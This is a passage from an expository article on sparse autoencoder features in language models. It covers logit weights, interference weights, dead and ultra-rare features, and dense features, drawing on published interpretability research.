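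Bricken and colleagues list three ways in which logit weights could overstate a feature's effect. The weights could be too small to make an appreciable difference, even after multiplication by the activation. The feature could fire only where other features make the promoted tokens extremely unlikely, as in the last column of the table above. Or the fixed matrix $L$ could be a poor approximation of the real normalisation.

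Ablation addresses all three, because the steps after the MLP include the real normalisation and the contributions of all the other features. The researchers removed A/1/3450 from every token of a text at once. In this model, nothing after the MLP moves information between tokens, so removing the feature from one token changes only the prediction of the next token.

In one short context, the feature was active on every token. Removing it worsened the prediction of all the tokens in Arabic script and improved the prediction of a full stop. In contexts where the feature was about half as active, removing it had smaller effects in the same direction. The only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic text shares with other scripts.

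These results confirm the small peak on the right of the histogram but provide much less evidence about the large peak at zero. The interface records how ablation changes the probability of the token that actually came next, so it leaves out tokens that never follow Arabic text, whatever their logit weights.

The researchers also tested the feature by forcing it on. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, which it would normally follow with more numbers. They then fixed A/1/3450 at the highest activation they had observed and sampled new text, which matched their interpretation that the feature represents Arabic script. This shows that the feature can make the model produce Arabic where the context gives no reason to expect it. The test is weaker evidence about the feature's ordinary role, because the effect on the odds is exponential in the activation and the maximum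 activation is far from typical.

### The same feature in two models

The large peak at zero has some width, so the feature slightly promotes or suppresses thousands of tokens unrelated to Arabic. A comparison between two models suggests that most of these small weights serve no purpose.

The activations of A/1/3450 and its counterpart in the second one-layer model, B/1/1334, correlate at 0.91, but their logit weights correlate at only 0.23. On a scatter plot of these weights with one dot per vocabulary token, the Arabic tokens cluster in the top right corner, where both weights are high. The other tokens form a round cloud in the middle, where the two weights are almost unrelated.

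A correlation over the whole vocabulary counts every token equally, so the many tokens that neither feature strongly promotes dominate it. Suppose a vocabulary has 5,000 tokens, and two features both have a weight of 5 for the same 50 tokens. If the remaining 4,950 weights are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is only about 0.2, even though the features agree exactly on the tokens they promote most.

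The extreme case is a pair of features for scientific citations, A/1/3949 and B/1/3321. They fire on "pone", the abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in identifiers such as "@pone.0082392", and occasionally on "pgen" and "pcbi", which stand for two of its sister journals. Their activations correlate at 0.98, so judged by when they fire they are practically the same feature, but their logit weights are negatively correlated.

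The only token with a high weight in both models is the full stop, which comes next in these identifiers. All other tokens have weights that look like noise. In the invented vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, a single shared token with a weight of 5 would raise the correlation by about 0.005. Chance correlations in the noise are typically around 0.014, so the sign of the total correlation would depend largely on chance.

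The noise does little harm because the other tokens are already very unlikely after "pone". The token itself, the attention block and other features all affect the prediction, and together they can push the probability of a random word close to zero. Multiplying or dividing that probability by 10 barely changes the training loss, so training does little to correct the weight.

A better comparison would use the effect on the predictions the model actually makes. Ablating every feature on every token would measure this directly, but Bricken and colleagues considered it too expensive. They instead calculated an attribution score for each position $j$ in a sample of text:

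$$a_{i,j} = f_i(t_j)\; w_{i,\,t_{j+1}}$$

A feature's score at each position is its activation on the current token multiplied by its logit weight for the next token. The scores for all positions form the feature's attribution vector. In "@pone.0082392", the score at "pone" is the feature's activation there times its weight for the full stop. The weight for "banana" affects the vector only if "banana" follows a token on which the feature fires.

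The models agree again on this measure. Pairs of features with similar activations generally have similar attribution vectors, which means they help predict the same tokens. Some of this agreement is automatic, because both vectors are zero wherever neither feature fires. The rest is informative, because opposite weights for the full stop would have given the two PLOS ONE features opposite scores. However, the score omits the softmax denominator, so it doesn't penalize a feature for promoting a token that fails to appear.

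### Interference weights

Bricken and colleagues attribute the cloud to interference. The dictionary has 4,096 features, each with its own row of logit weights, but the features affect the logits through a residual stream with 128 dimensions. Every row is therefore a combination of the same 128 patterns over the vocabulary. The model can't set each weight independently, so a change that strengthens a useful weight also shifts many others, most of which would ideally be zero.

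In another note in Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Chris Olah listed interference weights as one of five hurdles remaining after recent progress on superposition. They affect more than logit tables, because any weight that connects two features through a space with too few dimensions can be interference. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say their team turned to attribution graphs, which trace a model's steps on a single prompt, mainly to avoid these weights.

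Their toy model makes the effect easy to see because the correct weights are known in advance. It compresses 100 inputs into 20 numbers and then tries to restore them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

The matrix $W^T W$ contains one weight from every input to every output. A perfect version would connect each input only to its own output, with zeros everywhere else. But $W$ has only 20 rows, so $W^T W$ cannot equal the 100-by-100 identity matrix, and some of the 9,900 weights that should be zero must be nonzero.

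The researchers removed weights one at a time and measured the effect on the loss to find out which were useful. The histogram resembled the one for the Hebrew feature, with useless weights around zero and useful ones to the right. When they trained a second toy model from another starting point, the useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one model were independent of those in the other.

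The resemblance is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the researchers stopped training early to get a better match with the language model. With longer training, the useful weights agreed perfectly between the two toy models, while the interference weights became more structured but still didn't agree. Olah and colleagues describe the work as very preliminary and ask readers to treat all its claims with low confidence.

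They also built a harder example, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of correct connections. Here the useful weights and the interference overlap in size, as they seem to in the base64 feature, so a rule such as "ignore every weight below 1" would delete some useful weights and keep some interference.

### Exact weights that still mislead

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. Unlike the toy model, it works on text and has a vocabulary, of 4,096 tokens. The model has no normalisation, so the matrix $L$ is unnecessary and a feature's activation times its logit weight is exactly what the feature adds to a logit. The features come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input.

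One of their examples involves no features. The model correctly completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Part of this prediction comes directly from the embedding of "IN", which has a logit weight for every token in the vocabulary. The largest weight is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight connects two ordinary tokens, so a badly trained dictionary can't have caused it.

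The model still gets the answer right because its components make different errors. The direct path from the input favours "␣Mrs", the attention block favours "ely" and the MLP favours "ATION". "E" is the only continuation that all three give a fairly high score.

Turner and colleagues define a weight's helpfulness as the average increase in loss when they remove it. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $f$ to token $v$, this is

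$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 - p_v(1 - e^{-fw})\big) + f w \cdot \mathbf{1}[v \text{ comes next}]\Big]$$

where $p_v$ is the model's probability for $v$ with the weight in place. For a positive weight, the first term is the cost of moving probability to $v$ and away from other tokens. The second is the gain on the occasions when $v$ does come next. For "IN" and "utions" there are no such occasions, so the weight can only do harm.

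Their second measure, effectiveness, estimates how much a weight changes the predictions, for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[f^2\, p_v (1 - p_v)\big]$$

The factor $p_v(1 - p_v)$ is close to zero for a token that is almost impossible wherever the source is active. The "utions" weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" far down the list and puts "T" and "E" at the top, followed by other upper-case endings.

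One feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest logit weights are for tokens in Arabic script. These weights are ineffective or harmful. Someone who saw only the logit table could reasonably conclude that this was an Arabic feature, even though the table shows exactly what the feature adds to each logit. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

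For other features, the plain table works well. A feature for Chinese text has its highest weights for the Chinese full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. Its lowest weights, for tokens such as "␣European" and "␣fran", are also easy to understand. Sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the top of the table.

These are individual examples, so they don't show how often interference produces the top entries in a logit table. The rate in this model may also be unusually high, because it was trained on about 98 million tokens, compared with 100 billion for the model with the Arabic feature, and its loss was still falling when training stopped.

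Calculating effectiveness for logit weights takes little compute, because a single pass over a body of text gives the average of $f^2 p_v(1 - p_v)$ for every feature and token. Turner and colleagues used 537 million tokens. They tested the measure by removing weights throughout the model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage in nearly every part of the model. The exception was the negative weights from features to logits, which fill the "lowest" column of a logit table.

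### How often the promoted tokens fit the explanation

Bricken and colleagues also tested how well logit weights match activations across the dictionary. In their blind rating of features and neurons, up to 3 of the 14 points depended on whether the promoted tokens fit the rater's interpretation. If some tokens didn't fit, the rater could still give a point when their weights were clearly separate from the weights of the tokens that did. The median score was 12 for the features' activation intervals and 0 for neurons.

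In a larger test, Anthropic's model Claude first wrote an explanation of each feature from examples of text on which the feature fires. It then received tokens it had not seen before and had to judge, from the explanation alone, whether the feature should predict each one as the next token. Half of the tokens came from the top of the feature's logit weights and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons.

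The explanation was based only on the encoder side and the answers only on the decoder side, so the test avoids the circularity of a label written with the output tokens in view. If we assume that Claude knew some answers and guessed the rest, a score of 74% means that it knew 48% of them, compared with 16% for neurons.

Some errors may occur because the top tokens include interference, like the Arabic tokens of the French feature. An explanation can also be too vague for judging whether a particular word fragment is likely to come next, and some random tokens will fit it by accident. The average excludes 460 of the 4,096 features, which never fired or fired on fewer than one token in a million. It also covers only promoted tokens, so it is not evidence that the lists of suppressed tokens make sense.

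## Features that almost never fire: what low density shows

Claude's test of promoted tokens left out 460 features. Bricken and colleagues count 168 of these as dead because they did not fire on any of 100 million tokens. The other 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million, which the researchers call ultralow density.

Readers can safely ignore a dead feature, but a feature that fires on one token in two million could still represent something real that rarely comes up in text. Bricken and colleagues excluded these ultralow-density features because they think the group is a by-product of training.

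### Two clusters in a density histogram

Their clearest example is the density histogram of run A/16, another dictionary for the same model. It has one peak near $10^{-7}$ and another near $10^{-5}$, though the second may be two peaks, around $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. They call the features in the right-hand peak the high density cluster, even though a feature with density $10^{-5}$ fires on only one token in 100,000. Almost all of the features in that cluster are interpretable, but almost none in the left-hand peak, the ultralow density cluster, are. This is an impression from browsing features, not a blind rating.

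Rare subject matter alone does not easily explain why interpretability collapses between the two peaks. More of the ultralow-density features also die with longer training. A feature that had found a rare but real pattern should survive, since it would keep reducing the reconstruction error.

Density alone doesn't always separate the clusters. In small experiments there was often a clean gap between them, but in large dictionaries with a strong sparsity penalty they often overlapped. In those cases, Bricken and colleagues also plotted each feature's encoder bias and the dot product of its encoder row with its decoder direction. With all three numbers, the high-density cluster is clearly separate.

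The dot product works because of what an SAE has to do. Suppose the activation vector, after subtracting the offset $b_d$, is exactly $a$ times the feature's own decoder direction $d_i$. With encoder row $w_i$ and bias $b_i$, the encoder computes

$$w_i \cdot (a\,d_i) + b_i = a\,(w_i \cdot d_i) + b_i$$

For a good reconstruction this should be close to $a$, so the dot product of the encoder and decoder vectors should be close to 1 and the bias fairly small. In the run that Bricken and colleagues plotted, the high density features have dot products close to 1. The ultralow density features have dot products spread widely on both sides of 0 and strongly negative biases. A feature with a dot product of 0 detects one direction and writes an unrelated one, so it can't be reconstructing a signal of its own. A strongly negative bias keeps a feature from firing most of the time.

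This check could also identify a feature that is rare but sound, because its dot product would be near 1 whatever its density. Single-feature dashboards rarely include these numbers. For a dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia plots encoder bias, encoder length and the cosine between encoder and decoder on a page for the whole dictionary, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. The cosine ignores length, so it can be well below 1 for a sound feature. For example, an encoder row of length 2 with a cosine of 0.5 still gives a dot product of 1.

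Rare features can have very clear meanings. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the muscle under the lungs). It fired on 159 of 500,000 data points, or 0.03%, and its description predicted when it fired with an F1 score of 0.97 out of 1. Density and interpretability were not correlated across that dictionary. However, 0.03% is about 300 times the one-in-a-million limit for the ultralow cluster, so this result doesn't show that features in that cluster are interpretable.

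### Thousands of features with one encoder direction

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, found a much larger cluster of rare features when he repeated Anthropic's experiment on an open one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. His *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) reports no dead features, but about 60% of his 16,384 features had densities below $10^{-4}$. That cutoff is a hundred times higher than Anthropic's, so the 60% isn't directly comparable with the 7% of A/1 features that have ultralow density. Still, his histogram had two distinct peaks, and he couldn't make sense of the rare features he looked at.

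Nearly all of these rare features had almost the same encoder direction, with 97.5% of them having a cosine above 0.95 with the group's average. Nanda found one input far along this direction on which 95% of the rare features fired. Their decoder directions varied widely, so almost 10,000 features in effect acted as a single detector with thousands of different outputs. They contributed little to the reconstruction. Without them, the SAE recovered 91% of the MLP layer's effect on the loss, down from 92%.

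Nanda trained a second SAE from a different random starting point, and the average direction of its rare features was almost the same as in the first, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. This made him suspect that the direction came from the language model and not from an accident of training, but he couldn't work out what it meant. When he forced a new SAE to avoid that direction, another cluster of rare features formed around a different one.

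A comment on his post offers an explanation that doesn't require these features to have a hidden meaning. A feature that does nothing useful still adds to the sparsity penalty whenever it fires, so training pushes it to fire as little as possible. It fires least when its encoder row points where almost no activation vectors lie. That direction depends on the language model's activations, so different starting points should lead to the same direction. If the researcher blocks the best direction, training finds the next best. A feature's weights change only when it fires, so they change more slowly as it fires less, and it can keep firing rarely for a very long time before it dies.

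Nanda found this persuasive, but not all of his results fit. The rare features in his SAE didn't have unusually negative biases. The explanation also predicts that they should keep getting rarer, but their densities started to rise after about 1.6 billion training tokens. Anthropic later reached a similar view. In an early 2024 update on its Transformer Circuits Thread, it attributed the ultralow cluster to the L1 penalty, which kills features before they reach a useful direction.

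### Dead features in newer SAEs

Researchers now have several ways to prevent dead features. Bricken and colleagues used resampling. They checked at four points in training for features that hadn't fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors, and reset each one to match an input that the SAE reconstructed badly. A common alternative is an auxiliary loss, which trains the dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

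In 2024, Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* described an SAE for GPT-2 XL with 131,072 features, most of them dead. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with no dead features for every language model they tried. But settings that gave almost no dead features on GPT-2 left 72% of features dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures.

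They trace the difference to the average activation vector $\mu$. Before training, when the biases are zero, the encoder computes

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input. If the average is large compared with the variation around it, a feature whose encoder row points away from $\mu$ starts with a large negative value that no input can overcome. Simon and colleagues measure this with the ratio $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each coordinate. It is below 1 for GPT-2 and about 15 for AlphaFold3. The predicted share of features that a ReLU encoder leaves dead at the start is

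$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $N$ is the number of samples used to check for firings. At $\gamma = 5$, the formula gives 20% dead for a check on 100,000 samples and 16% for a check on 4.7 million. The features are identical in both cases; the larger check just catches more rare firings.

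Centring AlphaFold3's activations first, by subtracting their average, reduced the share of features dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. Bricken and colleagues had already centred their activations in a similar way, so a large average is unlikely to explain the dead features in A/1. Simon and colleagues also note that a strong sparsity penalty or a high learning rate can kill features later in training.

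Ultra-rare features still exist, though researchers may now count them as dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built from artificial data, found more dead features in SAEs with only about 15 features active per input, even with an auxiliary loss. Many of these features still fired occasionally, but the gaps between firings were far longer than the period after which the training software declares a feature dead. Researchers choose that period, and *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses 5 million activation vectors, a twentieth of Anthropic's figure.

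An SAE with few dead features can still miss rare patterns in its data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tests this on artificial data with known features and frequencies. Resampling and auxiliary losses improved recovery even among the rarest features, but the paper's own method, BeFOND, recovered more at every frequency level. The methods ran at different levels of sparsity, and the breakdown by frequency comes from a single run.

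### How many firings a dashboard can catch

Neuronpedia's dashboards for the layer 12 dictionary of Gemma 2 2B use 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens, less than a twentieth of Anthropic's sample. If firings were independent, the number of times a feature with true density $p$ fires in $N$ tokens would follow a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda = Np$, and the chance of seeing no firings would be $e^{-\lambda}$.

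| True density | Expected firings | Chance of none, if independent | Chance of none, if firings come in fives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 47 | practically zero | 0.008% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 4.7 | 0.9% | 39% |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.47 | 62% | 91% |

A feature from the left peak of the A/16 histogram would therefore look dead in about 62% of such samples. A feature with a density of $10^{-6}$ would usually show up, but it would fire 4.7 times on average with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so its measured density could easily be half or double the true one. A feature that never fires in the sample may still have a density of up to about $6 \times 10^{-7}$, where the chance of seeing no firings drops to 5%.

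The last column is more realistic because firings cluster within documents. A document about Hebrew grammar contains many Hebrew words, so including it in the sample adds many firings of a Hebrew feature at once. If firings come in groups of $m$, the sample contains only $\lambda / m$ independent events on average, and the relative error grows from $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ to $\sqrt{m/\lambda}$. Bricken and colleagues reduced this problem by taking only 10 tokens from each context, so their 100 million tokens came from about 10 million contexts. Neuronpedia's sample uses every token of fewer than 37,000 prompts.

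Neuronpedia's rounding hides differences among the rarest features. A feature listed at 0.000% could have fired anywhere from 0 to 23 times on this sample. The left edge of a density histogram has a similar problem, because a logarithmic scale cannot show zero. One of Nanda's charts has a spike at −6.5 made up of features that never fired, which a reader could mistake for a cluster with a density of one in three million.

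For ordinary features, the sampling error is small. Feature 6859 of this dictionary fires on terms related to "density", and Neuronpedia lists its density as 0.216%. That is about 10,200 firings, with a relative error of 1% if the firings are independent and about 2% if they occur in clusters of five. Using different text could change the figure by far more.

### The text behind the number

A feature's density is an average over the kinds of text in the sample:

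$$\text{density}_i = \sum_k q_k\, \rho_{i,k}$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of tokens from text of type $k$, and $\rho_{i,k}$ is the share of those tokens on which feature $i$ fires. A feature that fires on 1% of code tokens and nowhere else has a density of 0.1% in a sample that is one-tenth code, and 0.02% in a sample that is one-fiftieth code.

The PLOS ONE feature from the one-layer model has a density of 0.02%. Bricken and colleagues conclude that at least one token in 10,000 of the Pile is an abbreviation for a PLOS journal in a citation, which they attribute to the dataset's strong bias towards scientific text. The feature would probably never fire in a conversation about cooking.

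Neuronpedia's dashboards use different text for different dictionaries. Those for the Gemma dictionary use the Pile, while those for a layer 50 dictionary of Llama 3.3 70B use LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The Llama sample is also smaller, at 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens, so a feature with a density of $10^{-6}$ would have a 28% chance of never firing in that sample. Neuronpedia lists a density of 0.598% for one of the Llama features, nearly three times the Gemma feature's 0.216%. The two densities were measured on different text, so they don't show what the ratio would be if both models read the same documents.

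Prompt length can make the measured density too low or too high. As with feature 20156, the Gemma dashboard uses prompts of 128 tokens for an SAE with a context of 1,024. A feature that fires only after 200 tokens of preceding text can't fire on the dashboard, although about 80% of the positions in a full context would be late enough. A feature that fires only on the first token has a density of 0.78% in prompts of 128 tokens and 0.10% in contexts of 1,024, an eightfold difference caused only by prompt length.

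### When other features take over the firings

A feature's density also depends on the other features in the dictionary. The smallest dictionary for Anthropic's one-layer model, with 512 features, has a single base64 feature that seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. In the larger A/1 dictionary, the main base64 feature and the digit feature share these strings with a third, which responds to strings that encode ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Base64 is equally common in both cases, but in A/1 no single feature's density measures how common it is. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts.

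Feature splitting makes a density histogram harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues found rarer features as they made their dictionaries larger, and took this as a sign that they hadn't yet found everything in the model. But some of this shift toward lower densities would occur even if a larger dictionary only divided the old features more finely, because doubling the number of features without activating more of them per token halves the mean density.

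Absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature still looks convincing. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on words beginning with S but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" fires there instead, and its decoder direction includes a small component of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed this component before ablating the "short" feature, the ablation no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The "short" feature was therefore providing the first-letter information that the general feature provides for other S words.

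The effect also appears in a toy model with known features. A general feature is present on 25% of inputs and a specific feature on 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE learns one feature that fires when the general feature is present without the specific one, and another that fires on the specific feature and writes both directions. The first SAE feature therefore has a density of 20%, although the general feature it appears to represent is present on 25% of inputs.

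For example, suppose both patterns have a strength of 1, their directions are perpendicular and every decoder direction has length one. Two separate features then need activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the input equally well with an activation of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. The first-letter features also tended to miss words that begin with the right letter when few features were active per token, and fired on more words that begin with a different letter when many were active. The density of a "starts with S" feature can therefore be too low in one dictionary and too high in another, even on the same text.

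According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind trained the successor to Gemma Scope with a version of the Matryoshka loss, which reduces absorption, and with a penalty that prevents features from firing very frequently. Because the penalty acts directly on density, it partly explains why those dictionaries lack very frequent features.

The density of a "starts with S" feature is a different quantity from the frequency of words in the Pile that begin with S, which can be counted without training an SAE. Density depends on the SAE, the text the dashboard uses, which S words the feature misses and which other words it fires on. It measures the frequency of a concept only if someone has checked that the feature fires wherever the concept occurs and nowhere else.

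## Features that fire on a large share of tokens

Dense features are those that fire on 10% of tokens or more, at the high end of the density histogram. That threshold is over a hundred times the mean density in the dictionary that contains the "dashboard" feature. Some researchers think dense features are training failures that a better loss function should remove. Others think they represent information that matters at nearly every token, such as the token's position in its sentence.

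Few features are dense. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs, measured densities in dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. Fewer than 0.06% of the features, or about 80 at most, fired on more than 10% of tokens. Dense features can still make up a noticeable share of the features active on any one token. In these dictionaries, where fewer than 100 features are active on the average token, fifty features with a density of 20% would account for ten of them.

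Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that dense features tend to be harder to interpret, and they suggested changing the loss function to reduce their number. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a similar problem with TopK SAEs. With 100 active features per token, dozens of features fired on more than 10% of tokens, and most of them seemed uninterpretable. With 20 active features, the researchers no longer considered the dense features a problem, so they recommended training sparser dictionaries.

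The number of frequent features also seems to depend at least partly on how the SAE is trained. Using a lower cutoff of 1%, Anthropic counted 261 in a TopK SAE with 50 active features per token and 13 in a standard ReLU SAE with 38.

### Why the sparsity penalty allows dense features

A JumpReLU SAE usually pays a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active feature. In a 2025 post on negative results with SAEs, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that the average penalty then depends only on the sum of the densities:

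$$\text{average penalty} = \lambda \sum_i p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the density of feature $i$. One feature that fires on 50% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 features that each fire on 0.1%. The penalty limits the mean of the density histogram but not its spread.

A simplified case shows when a dense feature lowers the training loss. Suppose an activation vector has a component of size $a$ along a feature's direction, and no other feature overlaps with that direction. Firing reduces the squared error by $a^2$ and adds $\lambda$ to the sparsity penalty, so it lowers the loss whenever $a^2$ is greater than $\lambda$. If the component is that large on half of all tokens, training favours a feature that fires on those tokens, whether or not the direction means anything.

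Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the density. Their penalty has the form

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i \left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the density at which the two terms are equal. If $p_0$ is 10%, a feature with a density of 50% costs six times as much as before, while a feature with a density of 0.1% costs only 1% more.

They trained SAEs with this penalty on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty removed most of the dense features and barely changed the shape of the rest of the density histogram. Reconstruction was slightly worse at the same sparsity.

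It is harder to tell whether the dictionary became more interpretable. Automated scores usually give every feature equal weight, so a dictionary could score well because most of its features each detected one pair of words, even if a few thousand unreadable features did nearly all the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues therefore also weighted each feature's score by its density. On this measure, the new SAEs tended to do better than standard JumpReLU SAEs.

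They were still unsure whether the penalty was an improvement. It may only divide a dense feature into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. The dense features may also represent something real that nobody has interpreted yet. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, which presents the same penalty, adds that if the language model uses some directions on most tokens, splitting them could make the dictionary less faithful to the model even while its interpretability scores rise.

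### Training again without the dense directions

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features, which they define as those with a density above 10%, come from the training procedure or from the language model. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, and found the subspace spanned by its dense features, which contains every vector that a combination of their directions can produce. They then removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left.

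The researchers trained a new SAE after removing the subspace of the dense features, and it had almost no dense features. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense features, and this one still had many dense features. They got the same result with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. Longer training didn't remove dense features, as their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

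If training produced dense features regardless of its input, new ones should have formed in the remaining activations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that dense features depend on particular directions in the residual stream. It is weaker evidence that those directions are meaningful, because any direction with a large component on most tokens would produce a dense feature, which would disappear once the direction was removed. The control doesn't rule this out, since features that rarely fire probably account for less of the variation in the activations.

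*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), an earlier workshop paper led by Sun, found that SAEs trained from different random starting points learn the same dense subspace but different dense features within it. For example, if two perpendicular directions are rotated by 45 degrees within their plane, they still span that plane, but their logit tables and top examples change. The dashboard of a dense feature may therefore show an arbitrary mixture of two signals that would each make sense separately.

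### Pairs of opposite features

Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A feature's activation can't be negative, so a single feature can represent only one side of a line. If a quantity in the residual stream is positive on some tokens and negative on others, the SAE needs a second feature for the other side. Sun and colleagues measure this with a score for each feature:

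$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i} \big( \cos(e_i, e_j) \cdot \cos(d_i, d_j) \big)$$

Here $e_i$ is the feature's encoder row and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. If another feature has a nearly opposite encoder row and decoder direction, the two cosines are close to −1 and their product is close to 1. Two nearly identical features would also get a high score, but the researchers found none. Most dense features score above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern also appears in GPT-2 Small, and in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

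The features in such a pair have nearly opposite logit tables. Reversing the decoder direction changes the sign of every logit weight, so the tokens that one feature promotes most are the ones that the other suppresses most. Their example texts differ because the two features fire on different tokens. Someone who opens only one dashboard sees examples for only one sign of the quantity.

### What dense features respond to

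Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features of Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automated test for each.

| Class | What the feature follows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation above 0.4, positive or negative |
| Context-binding | A main idea of the current text | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the expected direction |
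| Nullspace | Directions that the unembedding nearly ignores | More than 0.2 of the encoder row lies in the ten weakest directions |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90% of the 100 highest or lowest logit weights are for tokens with the same first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | The word's class predicts firing with a score (AUC) above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
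| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine above 0.75 |

Sentence and paragraph position features are common before layer 10, and meaningful-word features are also concentrated in the early layers. Context-binding features appear in the middle of the model. The number of dense features rises in the last two layers. At layer 25, 40% of the dense features are nullspace features and 20% are alphabet features. There are 21 dense alphabet features at that layer, so the dictionary has about 105 dense features.

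Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy combinations of sparse features. Classifying a feature doesn't always explain it. For example, the PCA features reconstruct the direction of greatest variation, but the researchers generally couldn't say what they mean.

Anthropic's April 2025 update provides some independent evidence that dense features can be meaningful. The researchers looked at the ten densest features in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features and found plausible interpretations for six. The ten included features for content words, line breaks, commas and tokens unlikely to end a sentence. With 30 million features available, the researchers had expected training to split such broad features into narrower ones, so they suspect that all ten have some interpretable role. The sample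 is very small, and the interpretations are the researchers' best guesses.

The transcoder's dense features did not form opposite pairs. Anthropic's explanation is that an SAE represents a state of the model, while a transcoder represents a computation, and two opposite states don't have to lead to computations with opposite effects.

### How dense features look on a dashboard

A feature that fires on many tokens can still have a readable logit table. Feature 15287 at layer 25 fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R, including "RI", "rb" and "ri". Someone looking only for a shared topic might dismiss this table as a list of fragments. Alphabet features like this one relate to the next token, unlike the first-letter features in Chanin and colleagues' work on absorption, which respond to the current token.

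The panels from the encoder are often less helpful. On a sample of 4.7 million tokens, a feature with a density of 16% fires about 755,000 times, so twenty top examples would cover only about one in 38,000 firings. The feature's activation histogram should be smooth, and also broad if the feature follows a gradual quantity such as position.

Top examples can hide the pattern in context-binding features. Features 7541 and 2009 at layer 12 form an opposite pair, and the active one often switches when the text changes topic. They seem to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. A dashboard that takes its top examples from many documents would show a feature that fires on casinos, healthcare and many other subjects.

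Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by steering, that is, adding a feature's direction to the residual stream as the model generates text. They gave Gemma 2 2B the beginning of a document and steered its continuation towards one feature in the pair or the other. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which feature's example passages the continuation resembled more. For features 7541 and 2009, the comparison was undecided in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same document, but in 71% when they came from other documents.

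This is consistent with the features representing whichever idea is currently active in a text, but the researchers can't rule out a single, very abstract meaning that applies to every text. The pair was also among those that responded best to steering, so other dense features in the middle layers may not behave this way.

### How a feature with an almost empty logit table can change predictions

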